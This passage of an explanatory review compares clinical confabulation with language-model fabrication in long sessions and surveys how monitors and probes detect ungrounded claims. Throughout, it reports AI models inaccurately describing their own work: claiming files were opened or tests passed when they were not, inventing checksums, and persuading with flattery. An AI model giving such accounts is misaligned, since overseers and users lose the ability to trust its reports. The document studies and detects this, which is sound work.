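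The models in both studies are small or old by current standards, and newer ones may be better calibrated. But Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 5 sometimes confidently stated answers it was unsure of suggests that the problem persists. Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence from repeated answers or from its internal activity, without relying on its self-reports.

### Register changes for many reasons

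Models' style often drifts in long conversations. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) used a language model to help write 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, then sent them to DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model went through every script three times, once with no special instructions, once told to be sarcastic, and once told to be cold and impersonal. Another model, calibrated against human ratings, scored the 90,000 replies on seven-point scales.

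All three models were supposed to stay cold, but their scores for empathic language rose by 0.5 to 0.8 points over the 100 turns. Scores for inappropriate communication fell by about three points in the sarcastic versions of DeepSeek and GPT but hardly changed in Gemini's. The models drifted back towards their usual style more in conversations about medicine, mental health and finance than in those about entertainment.

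The study by Reani and colleagues shows that a monitor would find changes of register in many long sessions, whether or not the model was inventing anything. They didn't measure whether the replies were true, so the study doesn't show whether drift is linked to invention. Spoken models can drift even faster. In *Style Amnesia* (2025), GPT-4o followed an instruction to switch from an angry voice to a sad one 82% of the time at the second turn and 40% at the fourth.

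A model may also pick up the style of its conversation partner. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) put models in conversation with each other and found that their vocabulary narrowed and their topics drifted. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners' style, including their use of bold type and how they ended conversations, but did not fully determine their topics. An agent that has just read many legal documents may likewise start to write in a legal style.

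Users often want the style to change. For *ConvoDrift*, Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues (2026) built a set of 15,727 conversations in which the tone changes to suit the user while the meaning stays the same. A passing remark about who the user is can also alter a reply. In Sadi and colleagues' study, models wrote answers about 45% longer when users claimed to be a patient, doctor or researcher than when they said nothing about themselves.

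In role-play, the same request leads to both a change of register and made-up details. If a user asks a model to speak as a ship's captain, the model will invent storms and harbours in a captain's voice. These details aren't ungrounded generation, because the model isn't presenting them as fact. A problem arises if the user later returns to a serious task and the model carries over a detail from the story.

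### Comparing matched turns

A change of register may only reflect the task, even when it looks like a good sign of fabrication. For example, in 100 replies from sessions like the shop owner's, all the letters might be formal and all the chat replies casual.

| | With an invention | Without an invention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal letters | 20 | 20 |
| Casual chat replies | 6 | 54 |

Flagging formal language would catch 20 of the 26 replies with an invention (77%) and correctly leave alone 54 of the 74 without one (73%). But it would flag every letter and no chat replies, so a flag would show only that the reply is a letter, which the user already knew from having asked for one.

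A fairer test would compare replies that are as similar as possible except in their grounding. For each invented claim, a researcher could find a well-supported claim on a similar topic, in the same kind of reply and at about the same point in the session. Raters who don't know which claim is invented would then judge which passage departs more from the model's earlier style. If they pick the invented one only about half the time, a change in style doesn't help detect fabrication.

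Reani and colleagues' method of replaying fixed user messages would allow even closer matching. A researcher could play the same script twice, once with the full contract attached and once with the relevant clause removed, and compare the replies turn by turn. The topic, the user's tone and the session length up to the first reply would be the same. If the register changed mainly in the sessions where the model invented a limit, topic and imitation of the user would be unlikely explanations.

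The empty hints in the guessing games suggest a similar test of whether a model drops its hedges. After the model writes that the limit is "probably" 14 days, a researcher could add a few exchanges that contain no information about the contract, then ask about the limit again. If the model drops "probably" more often than when the researcher repeats the question immediately, the extra exchanges have made the claim sound firmer without supporting it.

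## Does resistance to correction reveal fabrication?

A user can test for uncorrectability, the third proposed warning sign, by challenging a claim and watching what the model does. Suppose the shop owner finds the contract again and tells the model that it only says "promptly", with no 14-day limit. The model could react in four ways:

- It refuses the correction and repeats that the limit is 14 days.
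- It defends the claim with a new invention, such as a later amendment that set the limit.
- It agrees and apologises, but its next letter still complains about six late orders.
- It drops the limit and everything that depended on it, including the count of late orders.

An apology followed by the same error is the easiest failure to miss, because the owner may read the apology and stop checking.

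In this example, the contract revealed the fabrication before the model reacted. Resistance could reveal an undetected fabrication only if models respond differently to a challenge without evidence, such as "Are you sure?", when they have made up the claim than when they haven't. If the user supplies evidence, the model's reaction is useful mainly for judging whether the session can recover.

### Explaining away the evidence

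*Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* describes A.R., a 77-year-old woman diagnosed with early memory decline due to Alzheimer's disease. When she saw pictures of cities around the world, she told stories about trips she had never made. When doctors pointed out discrepancies, she gave plausible explanations, including why she had no photographs of the trips. These explanations were secondary confabulations, like Henry's claim that his four children were adopted.

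A secondary confabulation can weaken the evidence that would have exposed the first one. A.R.'s lack of photographs was evidence against her journeys until she explained why they were missing. Similarly, the checksums that OpenAI's o3 reported made nonexistent files look real. But people who really travelled also lose their photographs, so explaining missing evidence isn't in itself a sign of confabulation. A.R.'s doctors knew the journeys were false because her husband told them.

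A patient can also admit that his memory is failing and still keep a false belief. A.G., an office worker, complained about his memory himself and remained aware of the problem for almost three years. But he told doctors that his wife had a lover and that she gave him sleeping pills every night so she could see the man. Later he was certain that his sister was stealing from his house.

A.G.'s case is not clear-cut. His wife did file for divorce soon after his symptoms began, his sister looked after the house and probably moved things, and his doctors considered whether the beliefs were delusions. He also admitted only a general weakness, not that these particular beliefs were false. Still, the case suggests that someone who admits to being generally unreliable may not correct a specific error.

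There is little clinical evidence on how well resistance to correction distinguishes confabulating patients from others. In Rensen's ratings, patients who were harder to correct tended to confabulate more often, but only among patients with Korsakoff's syndrome. The nearest comparison comes from the task with two faces, in which patients who acted on false ideas were much slower to abandon a choice that had stopped working.

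### A treatment based on correction

Confabulating patients don't resist every kind of correction. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* reports a 2017 trial with 20 patients at a hospital in Granada, Spain. All acted on their false ideas and had confabulated for at least three months without improving. Most had suffered strokes, head injuries or burst aneurysms.

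Ten patients started treatment at once, and the other ten went on a waiting list for three weeks. The treatment consisted of nine sessions over three weeks, each with the same steps:

1. The patient studied 12 items, such as words, pictures, news stories or photographs from the patient's own life.
2. The patient recalled the items immediately and again ten minutes later. For each one, the patient also had to say whether it was something seen, heard or imagined, and who had presented it.
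3. After each recall, the therapist went through the right and wrong answers and showed the original items again, so that there could be no doubt about the errors.
4. The therapist told the patient to think before answering, and that no answer was better than a guess.

Before and after the three weeks, the researchers counted the patients' answers in three sessions with different material and no feedback.

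| Average number of | Treated patients, before → after | Waiting patients, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confabulations | 30.0 → 8.1 | 29.9 → 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 → 42.6 | 20.9 → 22.0 |
| Questions left unanswered | 26.3 → 22.3 | 29.5 → 19.2 |

The treated patients left no more questions unanswered than before, so they didn't improve by falling silent. Relatives and therapists reported that nine of the ten also stopped acting on false ideas outside the sessions, while all ten waiting patients continued to do so. Five of the waiting patients later completed the treatment and then averaged 11.0 confabulations. The other five left hospital too early to complete it.

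The researchers followed up only five of the treated patients. Three averaged 14.7 confabulations after three months, one had none after nine months, and one had six after 18 months. The benefit can therefore last, but five patients are too few to show how often it does.

The trial has other weaknesses. The researchers didn't assign patients at random. At first they alternated between the groups, and later they put patients from the city on the waiting list and patients from elsewhere in the treatment group. The therapist knew who had received treatment. The waiting patients had no comparable sessions, so the treated patients may have benefited from the extra attention as well as the feedback. The researchers also excluded people with dementia or a history of alcohol abuse, so the results may not apply to A.R. or to most patients with Korsakoff's syndrome.

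Even so, the large difference between the groups is good evidence that confabulation isn't always permanent, even months after an injury. The treated patients still did badly at learning and recalling word lists. The researchers suggest that the patients had kept some ability to check their memories but weren't using it.

The trial may also explain why arguments at home so often fail. Relatives can rarely produce decisive proof, so patients can respond with secondary confabulations, and patients may trust relatives less than a therapist. The researchers report that unsystematic confrontation by relatives sometimes increases confabulation. A patient who rejects a daughter's correction might therefore accept one from a therapist who can show the original photograph.

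### Agreeing is not the same as revising

The trial measured what patients later recalled, not whether they agreed with the therapist. The same distinction matters for models, which can write an apology without changing anything else. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two Gemini 2.5 models ambiguous requests and then clarified them. For example, a user might ask for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the model might assume a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers investigating a failed launch, but the new version still plays down the failure.

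| Task | Acknowledged the correction | Revised the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | 84.0% | 94.3% |
| Planning | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Coding | 93.5% | 86.4% |

The model must have acknowledged the correction without revising its work in at least 7% of the coding trials, and revised its work without acknowledging the correction in at least 10% of the writing trials. Acknowledgement is therefore an unreliable sign of whether the model revised its work. However, these corrections concerned what the user wanted, not facts the model had invented, and one of the Gemini models did the scoring.

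Lin and colleagues also ran a small test in which they told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer. The success rate rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the measured traces of the old assumption disappeared, but most attempts still failed.

Ideas that a user has explicitly rejected can also come back. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) examined tasks that ten models got wrong only when the conversation included a proposal the user had rejected. The rejected proposal appeared in 59.6% of these errors. The figure covers only those errors, so it doesn't show how often rejected ideas return in general.

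One possible reason is that the rejected text is still in the context window, where the model can copy it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this in six very small models acting as agents. Before a tool call failed, the models gave it a probability of 0.06 among four possible actions. After the transcript recorded the call and its error message, the probability of repeating it rose to 0.54. About 83% of the effect came from the failed call itself rather than from the error message.

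Telling the models not to repeat the call didn't reduce the effect. Deleting the failed attempt made it worse, because it put the model back in the situation that had led to the error. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. Leading models are hundreds of times larger than those tested and may not behave this way, but the experiment shows that a model can repeat an error without anything like a patient's conviction.

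Larger models can be affected by their earlier answers too. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) asked models about videos and revealed clues over several turns. For three models, including GPT-4.1, removing their earlier replies improved accuracy about as much as having the user point out which were wrong. Telling one of the other two models to "ignore your earlier answers" didn't help.

A correction may also last only until the session ends. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) studied harmful replies rather than false claims. The models it tested accepted every correction within the same conversation but returned to roughly their original behaviour in new ones, although the study partly assumed this return rather than measuring it. The assumption is reasonable for a model that keeps no notes between sessions. The treated patients, by contrast, did better on new material, and some still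 did months later.

### Giving up true claims

A model may give way when challenged even if it hasn't made anything up. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models with extended reasoning switched off. A simulated user asked a question, then pushed a particular answer for three turns.

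| What the user pushed | Conversations in which the model gave way |
| --- | --- |
| A wrong answer about an easily checked fact | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that one clue rules out | 6.4% |
| An exact figure for something unknowable | 8.0% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that takes many clues to rule out | 29.7% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

On the hard puzzles, models gave way in 35.5% of conversations when they couldn't reliably solve the puzzle, but in only 3.5% when they could. With reasoning set to maximum, neither of the two models tested accepted any wrong answers to puzzles or sets of equations. Whether a model gives way therefore depends mostly on whether it can check the claim. In a long session, a model may be unable to recheck a well-grounded claim once the source has dropped out of the context window, and it might then give up that claim as readily as an invented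 one.

Other studies have found different rates. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4–11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15–34% when given false objections. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) reports that Claude, GPT and Phi models kept at least 97% of their correct answers to answerable questions. But when models had correctly handled a question with no answer, a follow-up query made every one of them more likely to go wrong.

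Much of this appears to come from training after pretraining. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of open models from different training stages. Models that had only been pretrained rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every version with further training did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

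### Defending false claims

Models can also persist in errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that a model responded to consultants' objections with "persuasion bombing". The underlying study is *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, which Walsh describes in more detail in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. Seventy-two Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts.

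When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added statistics and other supporting information. If they persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but its conclusion stayed the same. After further challenges, its replies used a wider mix of arguments, claims to credibility and attempts at rapport.

The education technologist Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. The second objection matters more here because, if several brands were reasonable choices, GPT-4 wasn't necessarily defending an error when it defended its recommendation. Treating that defence as a sign of fabrication would also require knowing whether GPT-4 defended its sound claims less vigorously.

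In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 and several Llama models up to ten attempts at mathematics, science and general knowledge problems with known answers. After each wrong attempt, another model that had the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing the answer. Scores rose for the first few rounds and then levelled off. On a hard mathematics test, even the best models remained 15–25% below what they could have reached by using all the feedback. The researchers attribute most of the lasting errors to a failure to use clear feedback, and they found that overconfidence didn't explain this failure.

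Failing to solve a problem even with hints, however, is different from persisting in a false claim. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the effect of objecting from that of supplying an answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, got 119 of 200 trivia questions right. Tran then continued each conversation in several ways.

| What the user wrote next | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
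| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked again | 0 of 81 | 5 of 119 |
| Objected without giving an answer | 12 of 81 | 71 of 119 |
| Stated the right answer | 57 of 81 | 10 of 119 |
| Stated a wrong answer | 1 of 81 | 77 of 119 |

Giving the model the right answer corrected 70% of its errors, and giving it a wrong answer made 65% of its correct replies wrong, so it was nearly as easy to mislead as to correct. Objecting without offering an answer did far more harm than good. This left 69 errors uncorrected, but the model may have replaced some of them with different wrong answers, so the figures don't show how often it stuck to its original claim.

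Tran also tested whether real evidence would correct errors that had survived a repeated question. As in the treatment trial, the content of the correction mattered a great deal. Across four models, a sentence from a relevant document corrected 67–76% of the errors if it contained the answer, but at most 12% if it didn't.

The same model can be both too resistant to correction and too easily swayed. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found both tendencies in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Having chosen an answer made the models more confident in it and less likely to change it. But they also gave opposing advice too much weight compared with supporting advice.

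### When persistence favours a claim

Whether persistence is a warning sign depends on how often a model keeps its grounded claims as well as its ungrounded ones. Suppose a user challenges 100 of each. The model keeps 40 of the ungrounded claims and 50 of the grounded ones. The likelihood ratio compares the two rates:

likelihood ratio = share of ungrounded claims kept / share of grounded claims kept = 0.40/0.50 = 0.8

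The ratio here is below 1, so a claim is slightly less likely to be ungrounded if the model keeps it when challenged. A ratio above 1 would mean the opposite. Half of the 200 claims were ungrounded, compared with 40 of the 90 that the model kept (44%) and 60 of the 110 that it gave up (55%).

A monitor that flagged every claim the model kept would have a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 50%, which is worse than flagging claims at random. Flagging the claims the model gave up would be only slightly better than random, and it would wrongly flag half of the grounded claims.

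With another model or another kind of challenge, the ratio could be well above 1. If a model kept 80 of the ungrounded claims and 50 of the grounded ones, it would be 1.6. The ratio can't be calculated from Yang and colleagues' factual questions and puzzles, because the user always pushed a wrong answer, or from Jiang and colleagues' study, because the models received feedback only when they were wrong. A model that never changed its answers would do perfectly in the first case and terribly in the second.

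### A fair test of uncorrectability

A fair test would challenge true and false claims in the same words and supply evidence in only some trials. For example, a researcher could prepare two versions of the shop owner's contract, one with a 14-day limit and one that only says "promptly", and collect sessions in which the model states a 14-day limit. The user would then write "I don't think that's right" and, in half the sessions, add the relevant clause from the contract.

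| | Objection alone | Objection with the clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The contract has no limit | The model should check the contract and withdraw the claim | The model should withdraw the claim |
| The contract has a 14-day limit | The model should check the contract and keep the claim | The model should keep the claim |

Some sessions should continue without any challenge, to serve as a control group like the patients on the waiting list. A model may drop a claim because the conversation has moved on, and without this comparison the researcher might think the objection caused it.

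The researcher shouldn't judge the result by the model's next reply alone. In Yang and colleagues' study, models gave way at some point in 16.5% of conversations, but were still doing so at the end in only 13.2%. Several turns after the objection, the user could ask which orders were late, without mentioning the limit. If the contract has no limit and the model again lists the six orders that took more than 14 days, the correction has failed, even if the model apologised. If it lists different orders based on a new limit of 21 days, it has replaced one invention with another, and the researcher should count that separately.

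## What would a better check on a long session look like?

Length, tone and resistance to correction are indirect signs that a model's claims lack support. More direct checks compare the claims with sources, compare the model's answers with each other, or measure its internal activity. Most of the evidence on these checks comes from single answers rather than long sessions.

### Checking claims against sources

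Checking every claim in a text for support is thorough but slow. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) that one sentence can contain tens of claims, each needing several searches. In a long session, much of the evidence is already in the transcript, but a person or program still has to judge whether it supports each claim.

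Small specialised programs can make that judgement in a fraction of a second. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) compared several on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that six models wrote from supplied documents. About 35% of the 2,700 test answers contained something the documents didn't support. MiniCheck, which checks whether a text supports a statement, had an AUROC of 0.66. LettuceDetect, which marks unsupported words, reached 0.86, but it was trained on other answers from the same collection.

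Ungrounded output is harder to detect in agent sessions. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct answers about code, tool output and documents, then scored detectors from 0 to 1 on how closely the words they marked matched the planted errors. On material from coding agents, LettuceDetect scored 0.17 and general-purpose language models scored at most 0.22. A small model trained for the task scored 0.60.

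Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, planted errors in records of real agent tasks and asked 14 models whether each record contained one. Guessing would score about 50%. The best model was right 72.4% of the time in English and 64.6% in Chinese. Newer models had little advantage in English, where GPT-5.4 scored 72.4% and the much older Llama 3.3 70B scored 70.6%.

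*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a far better result for FaithDetector, a program that checks a coding agent's work report against the record of the session up to that point. FaithDetector gives GPT-6 Astra a checklist of common misreports, drawn from cases where an agent admitted an error after a user challenged it. On 419 reports from real sessions, it scored 93.1% on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The same model scored about 80% without the checklist, when asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

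FaithDetector used a newer model than Qiu and colleagues did, and it looked for natural errors in a single report rather than planted errors anywhere in a session. Any of these differences could explain the better score. The researchers who wrote the checklist also labelled the reports, so the labels may miss the same errors as the checklist.

### Comparing repeated answers

If a model is guessing, it may guess differently each time. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect hallucinations, measures this. A program collects several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

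semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of answers with meaning c, and the sum runs over all the meanings. Suppose the shop owner's model answers the question about the delivery limit ten times. If it answers "14 days" five times, "30 days" three times and "7 days" twice, the semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. If all ten answers mean "14 days", it is 0.

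A score of 0 doesn't show that the contract contains a 14-day limit. The model may give the same answer each time because 14 days is common in such contracts. Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, note that entropy-based methods often miss such inventions, to which the model assigns a high probability.

Once "14 days" is in the transcript of a long session, the model will probably repeat it every time, so a monitor would have to rerun the question from a point before the claim first appeared.

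### Measuring internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers inside a model as it processes a word to estimate the probability that the word is part of something made up. To train probes for long answers, Obeso and colleagues had a Claude model with web search label the names, dates, citations and similar details in models' answers as supported or unsupported. They also tried adding small trainable components, called adapters, to the model. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

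| Detector | Trivia answers (TriviaQA) | Long factual answers (LongFact) | Long medical answers (HealthBench) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Probe | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The probes work much better than semantic entropy in long answers. But with a cutoff that wrongly flags 10% of the supported details in LongFact, even the better probe catches only 72% of the unsupported ones. The labels are also imperfect. They matched a human's labels in 84% of 50 cases, and in a test with planted errors, the labelling model wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

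Obeso and colleagues designed these probes to detect details that are false about the world, not contradictions of a document in the session. To detect those contradictions, Rathmayr and colleagues give the documents, the question and the finished answer to a second model, called an observer, and apply a probe to the observer's internal activity. This also works when outsiders can't access the internal activity of the model that wrote the answer.

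On RAGTruth, probes on four observers scored AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89. When the researchers asked the same observers whether the answer contained anything unsupported, the AUROCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.73. They used only one wording of the question, so better prompts might narrow the gap. Averaging the best probe's score with LettuceDetect's gave an AUROC of 0.92.

That figure somewhat overstates the detector's performance because the six models invent content at very different rates, so a detector scores higher by recognising which kind of model wrote an answer. For GPT-4's answers alone, the combined AUROC was 0.87. Answer length by itself had an AUROC of 0.66, but it explains little of the result, since comparing only answers of similar length lowered the best probe's AUROC by just 0.013. None of the inputs was longer than about 2,700 tokens, so the study doesn't show how the method would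 perform on a long session.

Other studies suggest that a monitor can't simply reuse a probe. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) finds that the pattern separating invented from sound answers in one dataset is almost unrelated to the pattern in another, though a modest number of new examples can recalibrate the probe. In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used a different internal measure, how strongly each sentence of a clinical summary drew on particular parts of the source. The measure had an AUROC of 0.77 in a medical model and only 0.59 in a general one.

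*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that a simple measure of the model's confidence in its own words beat probes in every tested model with more than 410 million parameters. The largest had 7 billion, a tenth the size of Llama 3.3 70B, where Obeso and colleagues found that probes did better. Pushing the internal activity in the direction the probe had identified did not correct the errors in any of the seven models.

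### Planted errors and natural errors

Researchers often plant errors because natural ones are rare and expensive to label. BN, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, tested whether success at detecting planted errors carries over to natural ones. They took doctor-patient conversations and their summaries, then removed facts from the conversations and left the summaries unchanged. For example, if a summary mentions knee pain and the altered conversation no longer does, the summary now contains an unsupported claim. Medical scribes checked and corrected the 570 altered conversations.

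For natural errors, four models wrote summaries and clinical scribes labelled the mistakes. The researchers then calculated the correlation between each detector's score and the number of errors. These results are correlations, not AUROCs, so 0 means no relation.

| Detector | Planted errors | Natural errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FENICE, an existing program for checking summaries | 0.45 | 0.10 |
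| SummaC, another such program | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| A language model asked to count the unsupported facts | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| A language model comparing lists of facts from both texts | 0.43 | 0.36 |

FENICE was the best detector of planted errors but was nearly useless on natural ones. Comparing lists of facts held up best, though its score on natural errors is uncertain (standard deviation 0.11). When the language model looked up each fact in the full conversation instead of a list, the correlation with natural errors was only 0.16, which suggests that checks that give a model an entire transcript may work poorly.

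The comparison is imperfect because the natural errors included inferences and misunderstandings as well as inventions. FENICE may have failed partly because the kinds of mistake differed.

Qiu and colleagues found that models that did well on their planted errors also tended to do well on natural ones. This is compatible with the medical study, because a test with planted errors can rank models correctly and still be a misleading guide to how many natural errors each will catch. Training on planted errors improved two small models on new errors of the same kind but made them worse on outside tests of English text and agent records.

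Too narrow a comparison can also make a planted error seem easier to detect than it is. In George Washington University's *Visualizing Confabulation Detection in Long LLM Responses by Watching Transition Vectors Change*, a researcher edited 20 AI-written replies about patients so that each recommended the wrong drug. An internal measure associated with truth seemed to drop between the word before the drug's name and the name itself, but the drop disappeared when the comparison covered a longer stretch of each reply.

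### Can earlier turns forecast a failure?

A forecast of failure would be more useful than a detector, because a user could stop before relying on a bad answer. Pendyala reports an AUROC of 0.81 for a program that predicts whether a GPT conversation will contain a failure within the next three turns. The program scores each answer on seven qualities, including relevance, structure, consistency and completeness, and tracks how the scores change.

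The program predicts a much broader range of failures than fabrication. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled every answer, and an answer counted as a failure if it had any of nine kinds of defect, including invented facts, not answering the question, incoherent reasoning and severe incompleteness. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels they checked. By this definition, 45.7% of the answers in the main dataset were failures.

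Several of these defects closely resemble the qualities the program scores. For example, an incomplete answer lowers the completeness score, and the next incomplete answer counts as a failure. The forecast may therefore show mainly that poor answers follow poor answers. To be useful, it would have to predict failures better than a simple rule based on that pattern.

Pendyala's strongest evidence for a real warning period is that the risk score was higher in the five turns before a failure than in the five turns before those. But if 45.7% of answers fail, independently of one another, 95% of five-turn periods contain at least one failure, so most of the earlier periods probably contained failures too. The comparison period also always came first, so a general decline over the conversation would produce the same result.

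The forecasts miss many failures. In the main dataset, a failure followed within three turns in 89% of high-risk cases, but also in 38% of low-risk ones. The difference was smaller in conversations the program hadn't seen. In one such set, a failure followed within five turns in 66% of high-risk cases and 52% of low-risk ones.

### Three checks modelled on clinical tests

The clinical tests that best separated confabulating patients from others with memory loss used questions whose answers the examiner already knew, such as the date or which pictures had repeated. An agent's session log can provide known answers for similar tests. The three checks proposed below are unproven in long sessions.

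Orientation questions would cover the session itself, such as which files the model has opened, which tests ran and on which version of the code, and what the user decided. At least one question should be about something that never happened. Another should be about a fact that has changed, because a model can confuse an earlier value with the current one, much as patients confuse the two runs of the picture task.

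*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse et al., 2026) describes a session in which such a question would have worked. A user asked a group of agents whether a cooling machine's water flow had shown any anomalies in a particular week. The detection tool returned nothing, but the agent writing the summary answered that it had found anomalies. Asking what the tool returned and comparing the answer with the log would have exposed the made-up finding, without any knowledge of cooling machines.

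To use source questions, a monitor would pick a claim that later work depends on and ask the model whether it came from a document, a tool result, the user or the model itself. The model should also have to name the passage. Several older models did barely better than guessing at telling their own words from a user's, so the monitor should never accept the answer as evidence. It should look up the passage and judge whether the passage supports the claim. An ordinary AI judge may not notice unsupported claims unless asked to look for them. In Badave and colleagues' data, one caught only three of the 17 sessions in which human reviewers found references to things absent from the record.

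The last check would come several turns after someone refutes a claim. The monitor would search the current plan, notes, summaries and files for the claim and anything that depended on it. As in the test of uncorrectability, an apology wouldn't count. The clinical model for this check is the task with two faces.

The monitor should question a copy of the session, so that the answers don't become part of the text the model continues from. The copy should have no access to tools, because the model could use them to look up the right answer, and that answer wouldn't show what it had been relying on.

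A program can often check a finished report by comparing its claims with the log, without asking the agent questions. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* counts a file as opened only if a line unique to that file appeared in the tool results. In that study, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Questions are more useful during the work, when an agent may be acting on an assumption it hasn't written down.

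### What the log has to contain

These checks depend on a detailed log. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the returned data. A reviewer could see from this log that the agent consulted the database, but couldn't check whether the data supports the agent's claim. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes recording the prompts, the replies, the versions of the agent and model, and the identity of any session that started the current one. The link between sessions matters when an agent delegates work, because a truthful claim about a file that a helper opened will look invented if the helper's log is missing.

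Some claims remain hard to check even with a full log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares 5,115 sessions with the agents' reports and notes that readers most need to check claims about outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed", but a log of actions is least able to confirm them. For example, a log can show that a test passed without showing that the test covers the bug.

### One session, step by step

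In this invented example, a user asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop sometimes sends customers the same confirmation email twice, and to fix it. The log contains these events:

- Turn 4: The agent opens two files, orders.py and mailer.py.
- Turn 7: The user allows three attempts to send each email.
- Turn 10: The agent runs 42 tests, and all pass.
- Turn 13: The agent writes that queue.py resends unconfirmed emails after 30 seconds. It has never opened queue.py.
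- Turn 15: The agent changes mailer.py to block a second copy of an email for 60 seconds.
- Turn 18: The user raises the number of attempts to five.
- Turn 20: The agent reports that the fix is complete and all tests pass.

The monitor then copies the session and asks five questions.

| Question | Agent's answer | What the log shows | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which files have you opened? | orders.py, mailer.py and queue.py | Only orders.py and mailer.py | Wrong |
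| Did the last tests run on the current mailer.py? | Yes | The tests ran at turn 10, before the change at turn 15 | Wrong |
| How many attempts does the user allow? | Five | Three at first, then five | Right |
| What did the load test show? | There was no load test | No load test | Right |
| Where does the 30-second delay come from? | queue.py | The agent's own message at turn 13 | Wrong |

The agent gets two of the four orientation questions right and fails the source question. The particular errors matter more than the total because they show what the agent can do next, which is to open queue.py and rerun the tests. *AgentSWE* (2026) reports a real case like the second error, in which GPT-5.6 Sol said that its final program produced the required output, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

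Suppose the agent now opens queue.py and finds that the delay is five minutes. It apologises and corrects its description. At turn 30, the monitor searches the plan and the files for "30 seconds" and finds nothing. But mailer.py still blocks duplicates for only 60 seconds, so an email resent after five minutes will get through. The agent fails the check because its design still relies on the false claim.

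When a claim turns out to be false, the monitor needs to list the decisions that depended on it, which a search for the original words can't do. If it isn't clear whether a decision depended on the claim, the monitor can rerun the session from turn 12 several times with the correct delay in the transcript. If the agent then usually chooses a much longer block, the 60-second block probably came from the false claim.

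### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate check raises mostly false alarms if ungrounded claims are rare. Suppose a session contains 1,000 claims, of which 2% are ungrounded, and a check has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. On average, the check would correctly flag 18 of the 20 ungrounded claims and wrongly flag 98 of the 980 grounded ones.

| | Ungrounded claims | Grounded claims | Total |
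| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms are right, or about 16%. In general,

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

where b is the base rate, the share of claims that are ungrounded. Obeso and colleagues' better probe, with its 72% sensitivity at 90% specificity on LongFact, would be right in about 13% of its alarms at this base rate. For half the alarms to be right at 90% sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise to about 98.2%.

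The base rate varies greatly with the task and with what one counts. Yang, He and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.2% of coding agents' reports. If the same check worked equally well on whole reports, about 84% of its alarms would be correct. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave agents small coding tasks with a tempting shortcut, and most of the agents had no runs in which they took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. But each agent had only 12 chances, so finding no cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%.

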